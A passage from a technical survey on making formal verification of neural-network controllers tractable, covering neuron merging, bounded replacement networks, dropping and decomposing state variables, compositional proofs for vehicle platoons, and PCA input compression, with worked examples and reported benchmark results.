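| Three convolutional classifiers for colour images | Pixels vary by 0.01, automatic tolerance | About 10% of neurons | Not given |
| Convolutional digit classifier, sigmoid | Input compression, average over 100 images | 28 of 784 inputs | 4.59 s to 0.78 s |
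| ACAS Xu | One property, with splitting | 61% of neurons | 7.38 s to 4.21 s |

A larger tolerance gives a smaller network but fewer proofs. One test used a sigmoid classifier with six layers of 200 neurons and let each pixel vary by 0.005. With a tolerance of 0.1, the reduced network kept 24 per cent of the neurons, and 69 per cent of the images that could be verified on the full network could still be verified. With a tolerance of 0.01, the figures were 37 per cent and 99 per cent.

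### Merging similar pixels

Images often have large areas of nearly uniform colour, such as sky or the background of a traffic sign. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter everywhere, so similar neighbouring pixels produce similar outputs. These outputs can cluster around any value, so the algorithm has to use the centres of the neurons' ranges as common values here. When it used only 0 and 1, it merged almost no neurons in a convolutional sigmoid network.

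The same idea can shrink the input. Ladner and Althoff put a layer in front of the network that copies the image, then apply the merging steps to that layer. For a colour photo of a truck, with each value allowed to vary by 0.01, all 3,072 values fell into 21 groups. The method also reduced the digit classifier's 784 inputs to 28. The tool represents the full image only as a box, which takes little memory, and builds a zonotope just for the values that remain after merging.

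The first layer again uses interval arithmetic for the merged pixels. One pixel may affect many neurons, but its error now enters each of them as a separate interval, so errors that would have cancelled later no longer do. Digits on a plain background are also a favourable case, and a cluttered camera image would probably leave more inputs after merging. Principal component analysis also compresses inputs, using how they vary together across a whole dataset ("Compressing inputs with principal component analysis").

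### Using a reduced network more than once

A reduced network is valid for every subset of the input set it was built for, because a neuron's range over a subset lies inside its range over the whole set. Methods that split the input set can therefore reduce the network once and use the reduced network for every piece, as Ladner and Althoff did in the ACAS Xu test.

Reusing a reduced controller is harder in a closed loop because the set of states moves at each step. On the quadrotor benchmark, Ladner and Althoff waited until four seconds into the five-second run, when the aircraft had nearly settled at its target altitude. They then enlarged the reachable set by a factor of 1.5 and built a reduced controller for the enlarged set. This controller was usable in 60 per cent of the remaining evaluations, or about six of the last ten. Whenever the reachable set drifted outside the enlarged one,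 the tool switched back to the original controller, and the reduced one was always usable again a step later. The final sets were only slightly larger than with the original controller. The test shows that reuse is possible near a steady state, but it doesn't cover the first four seconds, when the aircraft is climbing.

Building a new network at every step avoids this restriction, but the extra work can take up the time saved, as it did for the ground robot that Zhang and colleagues tested. Raising the tolerance from 4 to 6 per cent of the widest neuron range in each layer slowed the run further, from 63 to 70 seconds. Choosing the groups with interval arithmetic is much faster than with their mixed-integer programs, but it gives looser ranges.

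Merging also weakens the link between state and command, which matters more in a loop than in a single pass. In the earlier example, with plant x⁺ = x + u and controller u = −0.5x, if x is within 0.01 of zero, the command varies by only ±0.005, so the ranges of the hidden neurons that produce it may well fall within the tolerance. If the tool deletes all these neurons, the command becomes a fixed interval, and the next set has a half-width of 0.015 instead of the true 0.005. The set keeps growing until the neurons' ranges exceed the tolerance and the tool stops deleting them. The tolerance therefore limits how far the computed sets can shrink, which is a problem when proving that the system settles very close to a target.

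### Bounding the difference from a smaller network

Xiang and Shao (2023), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems*, accept any smaller network, including one made by pruning or distillation, and bound how far its output can be from the original's. If π is the original controller, π̂ the smaller one and U a set of inputs, the bound is

ρ = the largest value of ‖π(z) − π̂(z)‖ over all z in U.

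To find it, they combine both controllers into one network whose output is the difference:

- The first layer stacks the two weight matrices, so both controllers read the same input.
- The next layers keep the two calculations separate, with one controller's weights in the top left block of each matrix, the other's in the bottom right, and zeros elsewhere.
- If the smaller controller has fewer layers, identity matrices pass its values along unchanged until the original catches up.
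- A final layer subtracts one output from the other.

Any verifier that can handle the original can bound the output of this network. The combined network is larger than the original, but the tool computes this bound only once, before the closed-loop analysis starts. At each time step, the tool propagates the set through the smaller controller and widens the result by ρ.

For example, the small network from the first section, y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), could be replaced by ŷ = 0.5x + 0.75, which has no unstable neurons. The difference y − ŷ is −0.25 at x = −1, 0.25 at x = 0 and −0.25 at x = 1, and it is linear between these points, so ρ = 0.25. The replacement's output ranges over [0.25, 1.25]. Widening this interval by 0.25 on each side gives [0, 1.5], which contains the true range [0, 1].

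Xiang and Shao's printed formula mistakenly widens the set by only ρ/2. Here it would give [0.125, 1.375] and miss the true output of 0 at x = −1. Since ρ is the largest difference between the two outputs, the sound choice is to widen the set by the full ρ.

They tested the method on adaptive cruise control, with the car in front braking. The original controller had five layers of 20 neurons, and the replacement had two layers of five, with ρ = 1.0234. Computing reachable sets for 300 control steps, or three seconds of driving, took 1.1 seconds with the replacement and 12.4 with the original. If the experiment used the printed formula, its sets are too narrow to count as a proof, but widening them by the full ρ would take about the same time.

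An error of 1.02 in the commanded acceleration is about half the size of the leading car's braking command of 2. If it lasted three seconds, it would shift the following car by roughly three metres, allowing for the delay in the car's response. This shift is tolerable here because the cars start at least 83 metres apart and the required gap is about 52 metres. If the margin were two metres, verification with the same replacement would probably return "unknown".

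The bound also has to cover every input the loop could produce. If U is too small, the sets may leave it, and ρ then no longer applies. Making U very large increases ρ, because the outputs of the two networks can differ more over a larger set. Ladner and Althoff's method avoids this problem by fitting the reduced network to the current set, but it may then have to build a new one at every step.

### Starting small and adding neurons back

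Recent work builds on Ladner and Althoff's merging. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, use it to find a set of pixels that is enough to fix a classifier's answer, however the other pixels vary within a given range. This takes at least one verification query per pixel, so small savings add up. Each query begins with a heavily merged network:

1. If the property holds for the merged network, it holds for the original, and the query is finished.
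2. If it fails, the tool takes the counterexample and runs it through the original network. If the original's answer changes too, the pixel has to stay in the set.
3. If the original's answer doesn't change, the failure came from merging. The tool restores some of the merged neurons and tries again.

This procedure reduced computing time by 41 per cent on handwritten digits, 36 per cent on small colour images and 56 per cent on traffic signs. The tool settled most of the pixels using merged networks and needed the larger networks only for the rest. A closed-loop tool could use the same procedure at a time step where the safety check fails, but checking a counterexample would require simulating the plant as well as running the network.

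The software that merges the neurons may also contain bugs. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, propose a two-part proof that an independent program can check. One part shows that the merged network's output always contains the original's, and the other shows that the merged network is safe. A tool can run an ordinary verifier on a merged network by treating each interval bias as an extra input that varies over that interval. The proposal is work in progress, with no measurements yet of how large the proofs are or how long they take to produce.

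### When a smaller controller doesn't help

Merging relies on neurons whose outputs barely change over the input set, so it works best on narrow sets. In the sigmoid classifier with six layers of 200 neurons, the share of neurons kept at a tolerance of 0.01 rose from 28 to 37 per cent when the pixels could vary by 0.005 instead of 0.001. Deleting too many neurons in early layers can also be counterproductive, because the added error widens the ranges in later layers and leaves fewer neurons there to delete.

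Compact networks have less redundancy than wide ones. The ACAS Xu networks have only 300 neurons, which is probably why 61 per cent of them had to be kept. Ladner and Althoff point to an earlier method that can shrink these networks to ten neurons in total, but the output sets then have a radius of up to 10¹⁷, which is too large to prove anything. When Ashok and colleagues compressed wider networks, digit classifiers with 50 to 500 neurons per layer, the last three hidden layers each ended up with about 30 neurons, with a small loss of accuracy.

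The controller may not be the bottleneck, as CLIPPER's results on the unicycle showed. The share of a trial run spent on the plant limits how much a smaller controller can speed up the analysis. If the plant takes a fifth of the time, as in the POLAR-Express quadrotor run, the analysis can become at most five times faster.

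## Finding and removing inputs and states that matter little

A smaller controller doesn't help much when the plant has too many states, or when most of the generators come from the inputs. The engineer can then try to leave some variables out of the analysis. This adds no error if the variables have no effect on the safety property, but if they have a small effect, the proof still has to account for it.

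The benefit of removing variables depends on the set representation. Going from twelve variables to six cuts a Taylor model's cubic polynomial from 455 terms to 84, but removes only six generators from a zonotope.

### Variables with no path to the safety property

The first step is to draw a dependency graph. Each state, controller input and command is a node, with arrows to the variables in its equation. Following the arrows from the variables in the safety property leads to everything that can affect the property, now or later, so the engineer can delete any variable that these paths don't reach. *Decomposed Reachability Analysis for Nonlinear Systems* (Chen and Sankaranarayanan, 2016) proves that, with Taylor models, if no path leads from one state to another, the starting value of the second never appears in the polynomial for the first.

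Suppose a car has to keep its distance from the car in front, and its controller reads the gap and both speeds. The odometer reading depends on the speed, but nothing depends on the odometer reading, so we can remove it from the model. We can also remove the fuel level, unless the model includes how fuel affects the car's weight and therefore its braking.

A fully connected network usually links every input to every command, so this step keeps any variable that the network reads, however small its weight. The quadrotor's controller reads all twelve states, so the graph removes none of them. Reduction can work much better on plants without such a controller. *Scalable Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Potomkin, 2024) splits the states of linear systems that switch between modes into blocks. When the safety property involves few states and the system has few constraints, this method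 can handle thousands of states with no additional error.

### Ranking the rest

For each remaining variable xⱼ, let c be the middle of its range and r half the range's width. If the slope of the controller's output with respect to xⱼ is at most L in absolute value throughout the box of possible inputs, replacing xⱼ with c changes the output by at most L·r. The engineer can rank the variables by this product. A state that also appears in the plant's equations has a second effect there, and the two effects add up.

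How much a variable can affect the command depends on its range as well as the controller's slope in that variable. In the controller u = 2x₁ + 0.01x₂, the slope for x₁ is 200 times as steep as the slope for x₂. But if x₁ stays within 0.01 of zero and x₂ within 5, x₁ shifts the command by at most 0.02 and x₂ by at most 0.05, so x₁ matters less.

In a ReLU network, a tool can bound the slope with the chain rule. A neuron that is always on has slope 1, one that is always off has slope 0, and an unstable one has a slope in [0, 1]. The tool multiplies these intervals by the weights, layer by layer. In the small network y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 1, the first neuron is always on and the second is unstable, so the bound is 1 − [0, 1] = [0, 1], which is the true range of slopes.

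Averaging the slopes at sampled inputs gives a quicker ranking but can miss rare regions. For the neuron ReLU(100x − 99) from the previous section, x would probably look irrelevant in a ranking based on 100 random samples. The sound bound instead overestimates the effect of x. It gives a slope of up to 100 and therefore an effect of up to 100, although the neuron's output never exceeds 1. A tighter method uses the difference network that Xiang and Shao built to compare two controllers. Here, the second controller is a copy of the first that takes c as input in place of xⱼ. Interval arithmetic on this network gives the correct limit of 1.

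A poor ranking doesn't make the proof unsound, because the ranking only decides which variables to try dropping first. Samples are good enough for ranking, as long as the next step uses a proven bound.

### Replacing a variable with an interval

The sound way to drop a variable is to let it take any value in an interval that contains all its real values, and to let that value change freely from step to step. If x₂ lies in [−5, 5], the controller above becomes

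u = 2x₁ + d, with d between −0.05 and 0.05.

The analysis treats d as a disturbance. This model includes every real run of the system, so a proof for the model holds for the system. Ladner and Althoff use the same principle when they replace neurons with intervals.

Dropping an input from a network adds an interval to the bias of each neuron in the first layer. These intervals can add more generators than dropping the inputs removes. Suppose a network has 784 inputs, each with its own generator, and 256 neurons in its first layer. Dropping 700 inputs leaves 84 input generators and adds up to 256 for the biases, for a total of at most 340. Dropping only 50 inputs leaves 734 and adds up to 256, so the total can reach 990, which is more than the original 784.

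Fixing x₂ at its mean of zero proves nothing about its other values, but fixing inputs can still be useful in training. *Canopy* (2024) describes a learned controller that decides how fast a computer sends data over a network. During training, a verifier computes the worst case over a range of one chosen variable, such as the queuing delay, and keeps the other inputs at the values just observed. This rewards the controller for good behaviour across many observed conditions, but each check covers only the conditions observed at that moment.

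### How a small effect grows in the loop

A disturbance of 0.05 may or may not matter, depending on what the loop does with it. As an illustration, let the plant be x₁⁺ = (a − 2)x₁ + u, where x₁⁺ is the next value of x₁. With the controller above, the closed loop is x₁⁺ = a·x₁ + 0.01x₂. If x₁ starts at zero, the largest possible error e from ignoring x₂ follows

e⁺ = a·e + 0.05.

| Step | Error with a = 0.9 | Error with a = 1.1 |
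|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.44 | 2.86 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 58.2 |

As with the wrapping effect, the error levels off when a is below 1, here at 0.5, and keeps growing when a is above 1. Unlike the error from wrapping, this error reflects states the system can actually reach. With a = 1.1, x₁ reaches about 2.9 after 20 steps if x₂ stays at 5, but an analysis that fixed x₂ at zero would conclude that x₁ never moves.

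With a = 1.1, the error stays below 0.5 for 20 steps only if the disturbance is at most 0.0087, about a sixth of its actual size. Disturbances from several dropped variables also add up, so twenty variables that each contribute 0.05 could together shift the command by 1. A ranking based on one pass through the controller is therefore not enough to decide how many variables to drop, and the engineer has to rerun the loop with the disturbances included.

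Dropping a variable can also hide the force that keeps a system stable. Chen and Sankaranarayanan give this example:

ẋ = x + 2y + 0.1y², ẏ = −6x − 10y − 0.1x².

Deviations in x would grow exponentially if y did not counteract them. If the analysis used one fixed interval for y throughout the run, the computed range of x would also grow exponentially. Chen and Sankaranarayanan instead recompute y's interval every 0.001 time units, so it tracks changes in y. After 4,000 steps, the width of the interval for x had fallen from 0.20 to 0.14.

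They also prove a general limit on the error. If the replacement changes the rates of change by at most E, the error after time t is at most (E/L)(e^(Lt) − 1), where L bounds how strongly the rates of change depend on the state. This limit can be much larger than the true error because L doesn't reflect whether the system shrinks or amplifies errors. For ẋ = −x with E = 0.05, the limit is 7.4 after five time units, but the true error never exceeds 0.05.

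### Justifying the interval for a moving state

If the dropped variable is a constant, such as a car's mass, its interval comes from the specification. If it is a state that changes over time, we must prove that it stays in the interval.

The simplest proof uses an invariant for x₂ alone. Suppose x₂⁺ = 0.9x₂ + w, with w between −0.5 and 0.5. If x₂ is within 5 of zero, its next value is at most 0.9 × 5 + 0.5 = 5 from zero, so if x₂ starts in [−5, 5], it stays there. The proof doesn't depend on x₁, so the engineer can finish it before analysing the rest of the loop.

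Now suppose x₂⁺ = 0.9x₂ + 0.5x₁. The same interval holds only while x₁ is within 1 of zero, and the bound on x₁ in turn depends on x₂. This looks circular, but the order of the time steps resolves it. Both bounds hold at the start. If they hold at step k and a = 0.9, then at step k + 1

- x₂ is at most 0.9 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 5 away from zero, and
- x₁ is at most 0.9 × 1 + 0.05 = 0.95 away from zero.

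Both bounds therefore hold at every step. With a = 1.1 the argument fails, because the error in x₁ passes 1 at step 12. From then on, the interval for x₂ is no longer proven, so the analysis has to widen it or stop.

Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a circular form for groups of agents, in which each agent's guarantee assumes the guarantees of all the others. The argument is invalid if a bound at one step relies on another bound at the same step. For example, "x₁ is small now if x₂ is small now, and vice versa" is also true when both are large, so it doesn't prove that either is small.

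In continuous time there is no next step to argue from, so Chen and Sankaranarayanan check the assumption afterwards:

1. Guess an interval a little larger than the variable's current range.
2. Compute the reachable set for a short period, assuming that the variable stays in this interval.
3. Check that the computed set stays inside the interval. If it doesn't, widen the interval or shorten the period and try again.
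4. If the check succeeds, shrink the interval to the computed range and repeat, which tightens the result.

The check isn't circular because the variable starts inside the interval and can't jump, so it would have to reach the edge before leaving. The assumption holds until then, so the computed set is valid up to that moment. If that set stays clear of the edge, the variable can't reach it.

### Splitting the plant into parts

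No published verification of a learned controller seems to rank individual states and drop those that matter little. The closest work keeps every state but splits the system into parts, and for each part it treats the states of the others as disturbances.

Chen and Sankaranarayanan choose the parts with an integer program that limits the size of each part and cuts as few dependencies as possible. The program weights every dependency equally, so an engineer could improve it by using the effects from the ranking as weights. On systems without neural controllers, they compared their method with Flow*, a Taylor-model tool that analyses the whole system at once. For a model of three cars with twelve states, their method took 0.68 to 0.81 seconds to predict just under a second of driving, while Flow* took 6.2 to 8.2 seconds. Their method took 515 seconds on the largest test, a set of coupled oscillators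 with 30 states. Flow* failed on every version of that test with 20 or more states.

The loss of precision can be large. In *Fast Reachable Set Approximations via State Decoupling Disturbances*, Chen, Herbert and Tomlin (2016) computed the states from which an aircraft can reach a target in a given time. The aircraft had four state variables: two for position, one for heading and one for speed. On a grid of 100 points per variable, the full calculation took 12.7 hours and 97 GB of memory. They then split the system into two parts with two variables each, treating speed as a disturbance in one part and heading as a disturbance in the other. This took 50 seconds, plus 36 seconds to combine the results, but the best set they found had only 21.7 per cent of the true volume. The smaller set is still sound, because the aircraft can reach the target from every state in it.

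That result came from dividing the heading range into 16 pieces and the speed range into two. Narrower pieces mean smaller disturbances, which at first enlarges the set. But each calculation covers only flights whose heading and speed each stay within one piece throughout, so dividing further eventually shrinks the set.

Li and Chen (2019), in *Guaranteed-Safe Approximate Reachability via State Dependency-Based Decomposition*, reduce the loss by letting the parts overlap. For example, they split a chain in which position depends on velocity, velocity on acceleration, and acceleration on its own rate of change into three pairs of neighbours. The position-velocity pair lacks acceleration, so for each velocity the method looks up the possible accelerations in the velocity-acceleration pair and uses this narrower range as the disturbance. It computes all the pairs together, one time step at a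 time, and a proof by induction shows the result is sound. For a six-state quadrotor model, memory use grows with the third power of the number of grid points per state instead of the sixth. With 100 points per state, that is a million grid points instead of a trillion.

Some systems don't tolerate a split at all. *Computing control invariant sets of nonlinear systems* (2022) gives an example with two states and two commands:

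x₁⁺ = 2x₁ + u₁, x₂⁺ = x₁ + 2x₂ + u₂.

The goal is to find the states from which suitable commands can keep the system within limits forever. Such states exist for the whole system, but none remain when x₁ is treated as a worst-case disturbance in the second equation. If x₁ and u₂ both range over [−1, 1], for example, u₂ can cancel x₁ exactly in the whole system. But a disturbance can take its worst value whatever the command is, and x₂ then doubles until it exceeds its limits.

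Shared disturbances cause a milder loss. The 2016 paper *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* shows that a split that would otherwise be exact gives only a conservative result when the same disturbance acts on both parts. For example, if one gust of wind hits two parts of an aircraft model, the analysis must assume the worst gust for each part separately, even if no single gust is worst for both.

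In *Scalable Forward Reachability Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Gates, Newton and Gatsis (2023) apply splitting to learned controllers. Their systems, a line of vehicles and a power network, consist of agents with linear dynamics, and each agent's neural network takes only its own state and its neighbours' states as input. At every time step, the method bounds these states with a box and solves one semidefinite program per agent. Each program contains only that agent's neurons, while a single program for the whole system would contain every agent's. Gates and colleagues report that the split significantly reduces computing time.

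Boxes around neighbours lose the relations between agents, so the choice of states matters. If each of two cars has a position known to within a metre, the gap between them is uncertain by two metres, even if the cars stay a fixed distance apart. Using the gap itself as a state avoids this.

### Checking identical parts once

Vehicles with the same dynamics and controller shouldn't each need a separate proof. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) use this repetition in *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* to prove string stability, which means that a disturbance doesn't grow as it passes from one agent to the next. Without string stability, a line of cars can turn a small change in speed into a stop-and-go wave.

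They train a function Vᵢ for each agent i that is zero at the agent's target state and grows with distance from it. A verifier then checks that

Vᵢ(next state) ≤ Σⱼ γᵢⱼVⱼ(current state) + ψ|dᵢ|,

where the sum covers the agent and its neighbours, dᵢ is the disturbance on the agent, and the weights γᵢⱼ for each agent add up to at most 1 − ε. If M is the largest V in the system, it follows that M⁺ ≤ (1 − ε)M + ψ|d|, with |d| the largest disturbance. This is the earlier error formula with a = 1 − ε. If ε = 0.1 and ψ|d| = 0.05, a system that starts at its target never has an M above 0.5, whether it has five agents or five thousand.

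Each condition involves only one agent and its neighbours, which allows two shortcuts. First, agents with the same equations, the same controller and equivalent places in the network can share one function V, so the verifier needs to check only one of them. In a star-shaped network, it checks the hub and one outer agent. Second, when influence runs in one direction, as in a line of vehicles that each respond only to the one ahead, a new vehicle at the back can't affect the others. Their proof still holds, so only the new vehicle needs checking.

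Zhou and colleagues compared the reduced method with training and verifying every agent, with a limit of four hours. The totals below include training.

| System | Agents | All agents | Reduced method | Verification alone, reduced method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle platoon | 10 | 1,773 s | 1,108 s | 41 s |
| Vehicle platoon | 50 | Over 4 hours | 1,108 s | 47 s |
| Drone formation | 6 | Over 4 hours | 1,200 s | 785 s |
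| Drone formation | 20 | Over 4 hours | 1,210 s | 791 s |
| Small power grid | 10 | Over 4 hours | 920 s | 521 s |
| Small power grid | 50 | Over 4 hours | 1,051 s | 614 s |

The reduced method takes nearly the same time for 50 vehicles as for 10, because its running time depends on the number of different kinds of agent. Training takes most of the time for the platoon. When five vehicles joined a verified group of five, reusing the old proof cut verification from 236 to 61 seconds, but the total time fell only from 1,868 to 1,653 seconds.

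The proof applies to the retrained controllers, not the original ones. In one simulated test with a large, slow disturbance, the original controller let speed errors grow by a factor of up to 4.6 from one vehicle to the next, so it could not have been proved string stable. After retraining, the factor was 0.99.

No two real vehicles are identical, and Zhou and colleagues account for some of this variation. They prove that if the equations depend linearly on a set of parameters and V is convex, checking the extreme combinations of parameters also covers every combination in between. The equations are networks fitted to data. To allow for their error, the method measures the largest mismatch between the networks and the real plant on a grid of points, then adds a margin for the gaps between points. The margin depends on how sharply the real plant's behaviour can change between points, and the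 proof assumes that the engineer knows an upper limit on this.

Reusing a reachable set takes more care than reusing a function V, because two identical vehicles have different reachable sets if they start from different states or follow different neighbours. One remedy is to look for a single set S that every vehicle stays in. Suppose the leader, once in S, stays there by itself, and a follower in S stays there as long as its predecessor is also in S. Then one check for the leader and one for the followers cover a line of any length.

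## Compressing inputs with principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces a controller's inputs with a smaller number of weighted sums. It is an alternative to removing inputs one at a time, which works poorly when many of them carry the same information. In a camera image, for example, no single pixel matters much, but a controller can't steer if all of them are removed. Whether a proof about the weighted sums also covers the original inputs depends mainly on whether the deployed controller uses the sums too.

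### How PCA works

PCA starts from a sample of inputs, such as the sensor readings from a few thousand simulated runs. The centre m is the average of the sample. The first direction p₁ is the vector of length 1 along which the sample varies most. Each later direction is the one with the most variation among those at right angles to all the earlier ones. If we keep k directions, the projection turns an input x into k numbers, called components:

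zᵢ = pᵢ · (x − m), for i from 1 to k.

The reconstruction turns the components back into an input of the original size,

x̂ = m + z₁p₁ + z₂p₂ + … + zₖpₖ,

and the residual r = x − x̂ is the part that the components leave out. No other linear method that keeps k numbers has a smaller total squared residual on the sample.

Suppose a controller reads two sensors that measure the same speed, each on a scale from −1 to 1. The readings x₁ and x₂ nearly always agree, so the first principal direction is p₁ = (0.707, 0.707). Both readings average zero over the sample, so reconstructing them from one component replaces each with their mean, s = (x₁ + x₂)/2. The residual is half the difference between the readings, with opposite signs for the two sensors.

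### Why high retained variance is not enough

A common rule is to keep enough directions to retain 95 or 99 per cent of the sample's variance. Variance is an average over the sample, so this rule doesn't limit the residual of any particular input.

For example, one input could be a warning flag that is 1 in one of 1,000 samples and 0 in the rest. Its average is 0.001 and its variance is 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.001. If the controller also reads ten other inputs, each with a variance of 0.1, and all the inputs are uncorrelated, PCA can drop the flag and still retain 99.9 per cent of the variance. When the flag is 1, the reconstruction sets it to 0.001, which leaves a residual of 0.999, and a controller that should brake in response to the flag would not brake if it read the reconstruction.

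The largest residual in the sample isn't a safe bound either, because an input outside the sample may have a larger one. A proven bound has to come from the set of allowed inputs. If that set is a zonotope, the bound is easy to compute. The residual is an affine function of x, so the residuals also form a zonotope, and a tool can compute the range of each coordinate directly.

### What each use of PCA can prove

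Verification can use PCA in three ways, which support different claims. Let the controller with two speed sensors be u = 11x₁ − 10x₂. When the two readings are equal, u equals the speed, but small differences between them change u too much. Under the specification, the readings may differ by up to 0.1, and u must stay between −1.2 and 1.2. Readings of 1 and 0.9 give u = 11 − 9 = 2, which violates the specification.

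| Use of PCA | Controller analysed | Computed range of u | Result | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the subspace | Original | [−1, 1] | No violation found | Equal readings only |
| Build in the projection | u = (x₁ + x₂)/2 | [−1, 1] | Proved | All readings from −1 to 1 |
| Add a residual box | Original | [−2.05, 2.05] | Unknown | All readings that differ by at most 0.1 |

Searching the subspace tests the original controller only on inputs that PCA can reconstruct without error, which in this example are the pairs with x₁ = x₂. Any violation found there is real, provided the input is also in the allowed set. The search cannot rule out violations off the subspace, and in this example it misses the one at (1, 0.9).

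*Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi, 2023) shows that image classifiers have the same weakness. The researchers altered images only along directions that PCA would normally discard, which held the last 1 per cent of the variance in a set of small colour photos and the last 5 per cent in a set of house-number photos. The altered images fooled ordinary classifiers about as often as a standard attack did, although this took roughly four times as large a change per pixel as the standard attack. People could still recognise the images easily. Random changes of the same size were much less successful, so testing a few random inputs off the subspace would probably miss the problem.

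The same limit applies when a neural network reconstructs the input. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) connects an image-generating network to a driving controller and verifies the two together, so the result covers only images that the first network can generate.

Building in the projection changes the deployed controller so that it reads only the components. Two inputs with the same components then produce the same command, so a proof over all possible components covers all the original inputs, including those with large residuals. The proof applies to the modified controller, which can behave quite differently from the original. For example, with readings of 1 and 0.9, the modified controller outputs 0.95, while the original outputs 2.

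A residual box keeps the original controller and accounts for what PCA leaves out. In the example, x₁ = s + r₁ and x₂ = s + r₂, with r₁ and r₂ each between −0.05 and 0.05. The command is then s + 11r₁ − 10r₂, and its magnitude is at most 1 + 0.55 + 0.5 = 2.05. This bound is sound and close to the true limit of 2. It depends on the specified limit of 0.1 on the difference between the sensors, which PCA can't supply.

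### When the residual box restores the lost dimensions

The residual usually has as many coordinates as the original input. If a tool keeps 20 components of a 784-pixel image and gives every pixel its own residual interval, the set has 20 + 784 = 804 generators, more than the 784 needed without PCA.

The set can also be wider than the original. Suppose the two speed sensors can vary independently from −1 to 1. The mean s then ranges over [−1, 1], and so does each residual, so adding the two intervals gives [−2, 2] for each sensor. A residual box is useful only if the allowed inputs lie close to the subspace, which they don't when each pixel can change independently.

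If the residual is small, a tool can use fewer generators by converting the residual into intervals on the first layer's biases, as with dropped inputs. With 64 neurons in that layer, the set then has at most 20 + 64 = 84 generators.

Xiang and Shao's difference network is another way to keep the original controller. It can bound how far the command changes when the controller reads x̂ instead of x. For the speed sensors, this bound is 21 × 0.05 = 1.05, and widening the modified controller's range of [−1, 1] by 1.05 gives the same result as the residual box. But for a large network, a tool has to compute the bound over the full input set, which may be the calculation PCA was meant to avoid.

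### How far an input change can move a component

With a built-in projection, the tool needs to know which components the allowed inputs can produce. Suppose each of n inputs may change by at most ε, from x to x′. The centre cancels, so component i changes by

zᵢ′ − zᵢ = Σⱼ pᵢⱼ(xⱼ′ − xⱼ),

where pᵢⱼ is entry j of direction pᵢ. No term is larger than ε|pᵢⱼ| in absolute value, so the whole change is at most

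δᵢ = ε · Σⱼ|pᵢⱼ|.

An input change reaches this limit when every coordinate moves by ε in the direction given by the sign of pᵢⱼ. Because pᵢ has length 1, the sum of its absolute entries is at most √n, which it reaches when all the entries are ±1/√n. Every component therefore moves by at most ε√n, which is 0.01 × 28 = 0.28 for a 784-pixel image and ε = 0.01.

If the small network is safe for every component value within δᵢ of zᵢ, the whole modified controller is safe for every allowed change to the 784 pixels. The set now needs only k generators. How much this helps depends on the method:

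- A Taylor model with a full polynomial of degree two needs 28 terms for six components, compared with 308,505 for 784 pixels.
- Halving every input once gives 64 boxes for six components and 2⁷⁸⁴ for the pixels.
- Linear bound propagation gains less, because the number of inputs has little effect on its running time.

The box of component values includes combinations that no allowed input can produce. An allowed input change has length at most ε√n, and a projection never makes a vector longer, so the vector of components also moves by at most ε√n, which is 0.28 here. If six components can each move by 0.2, a corner of their box is 0.2 × √6 = 0.49 from the centre, which is beyond that limit. A tool that can handle more generators can exclude these impossible combinations by treating the projection as an affine layer, which gives the exact set of components as a zonotope with 784 generators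 in six dimensions.

For k components, the limit on the whole vector is ε times a number between √k and √n. Finding this number exactly is NP-hard, but *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations* (Awasthi, Jain and colleagues, 2020) gives a fast algorithm that computes a proven upper bound. The paper also uses sparse PCA, which favours directions with few non-zero entries, to find directions that retain most of the signal and amplify input changes less. Two sets of directions that retain the same variance can therefore differ in how easy they make verification.

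### A case study with handwritten digits

*The Power of Typed Affine Decision Structures* (Nolte, Schlüter and colleagues, 2023) tests these ideas on MNIST, a set of 70,000 handwritten digit images with 784 pixels each. To verify a ReLU network, the method first turns it into a typed affine decision structure, which resembles a decision tree with identical branches merged. Each inner node checks a linear inequality, and each leaf holds an affine function. To check a small region around an image, the method removes all branches that no input in the region can reach. If every remaining leaf gives the correct digit, the network is robust in that region. Otherwise, the structure describes exactly which inputs in the region the network misclassifies.

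This analysis is exact, and the structure can grow exponentially with the size of the network. The direct method works only for quite small MNIST networks, so Nolte and colleagues put a PCA projection in front of a network with five layers of ten neurons. They first inserted the projection and reconstruction before an existing network, but training a new network directly on the components gave much better accuracy when there were few components.

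| Inputs to the network | Accuracy | Nodes in the structure | Reported robustness result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 components | 46% | 51 | Errors found near one image of a 9 |
| 6 components | 74% | About 4,600 | None |
| About a tenth of the original dimensions | About 90% | Not reported | None |
| All 784 pixels | 91% | Not reported | None |

In the two-component test, each component could vary by 0.3. The structure showed that the network classified the original image correctly but misclassified other points in this region. One of these points corresponds to an image that looks almost identical to the original 9, but the network labels it as a 5. The published examples therefore include a disproof of robustness but no completed proof. Nolte and colleagues report the sizes of the structures but not running times, so the study doesn't show how much time PCA saves.

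The largest sum of absolute entries among the first six directions is about 20, so if the network had been correct throughout the region, it would have been robust to changes of up to 0.3/20 = 0.015 in every pixel. A failure in the region doesn't settle whether the network is robust to such changes until someone checks the corresponding image, which may differ from the original by more than 0.015 in some pixels.

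The printed robustness theorem omits the factor ε from the size of the region, although the lemma before it includes it. The correct half-width is ε times the largest sum of absolute entries.

The classifier in the study processes one image at a time, whereas a controller's errors affect its later inputs. The classifier's 90 per cent accuracy on separate images is therefore weak evidence of how well a controller would steer after the same compression.

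### Choosing the number of components

More components usually improve task performance but make verification slower. Pfrommer and colleagues suggest starting with enough components to retain 95 to 99 per cent of the variance, then trying values nearby. Each of their colour photos has 3,072 inputs, and 620 components retain 99 per cent of the variance. With 450 components, accuracy was 85.8 per cent, compared with 87.8 per cent for the same kind of classifier without PCA. On the house numbers, accuracy was 91.4 per cent with 150 components and 92.6 per cent without PCA.

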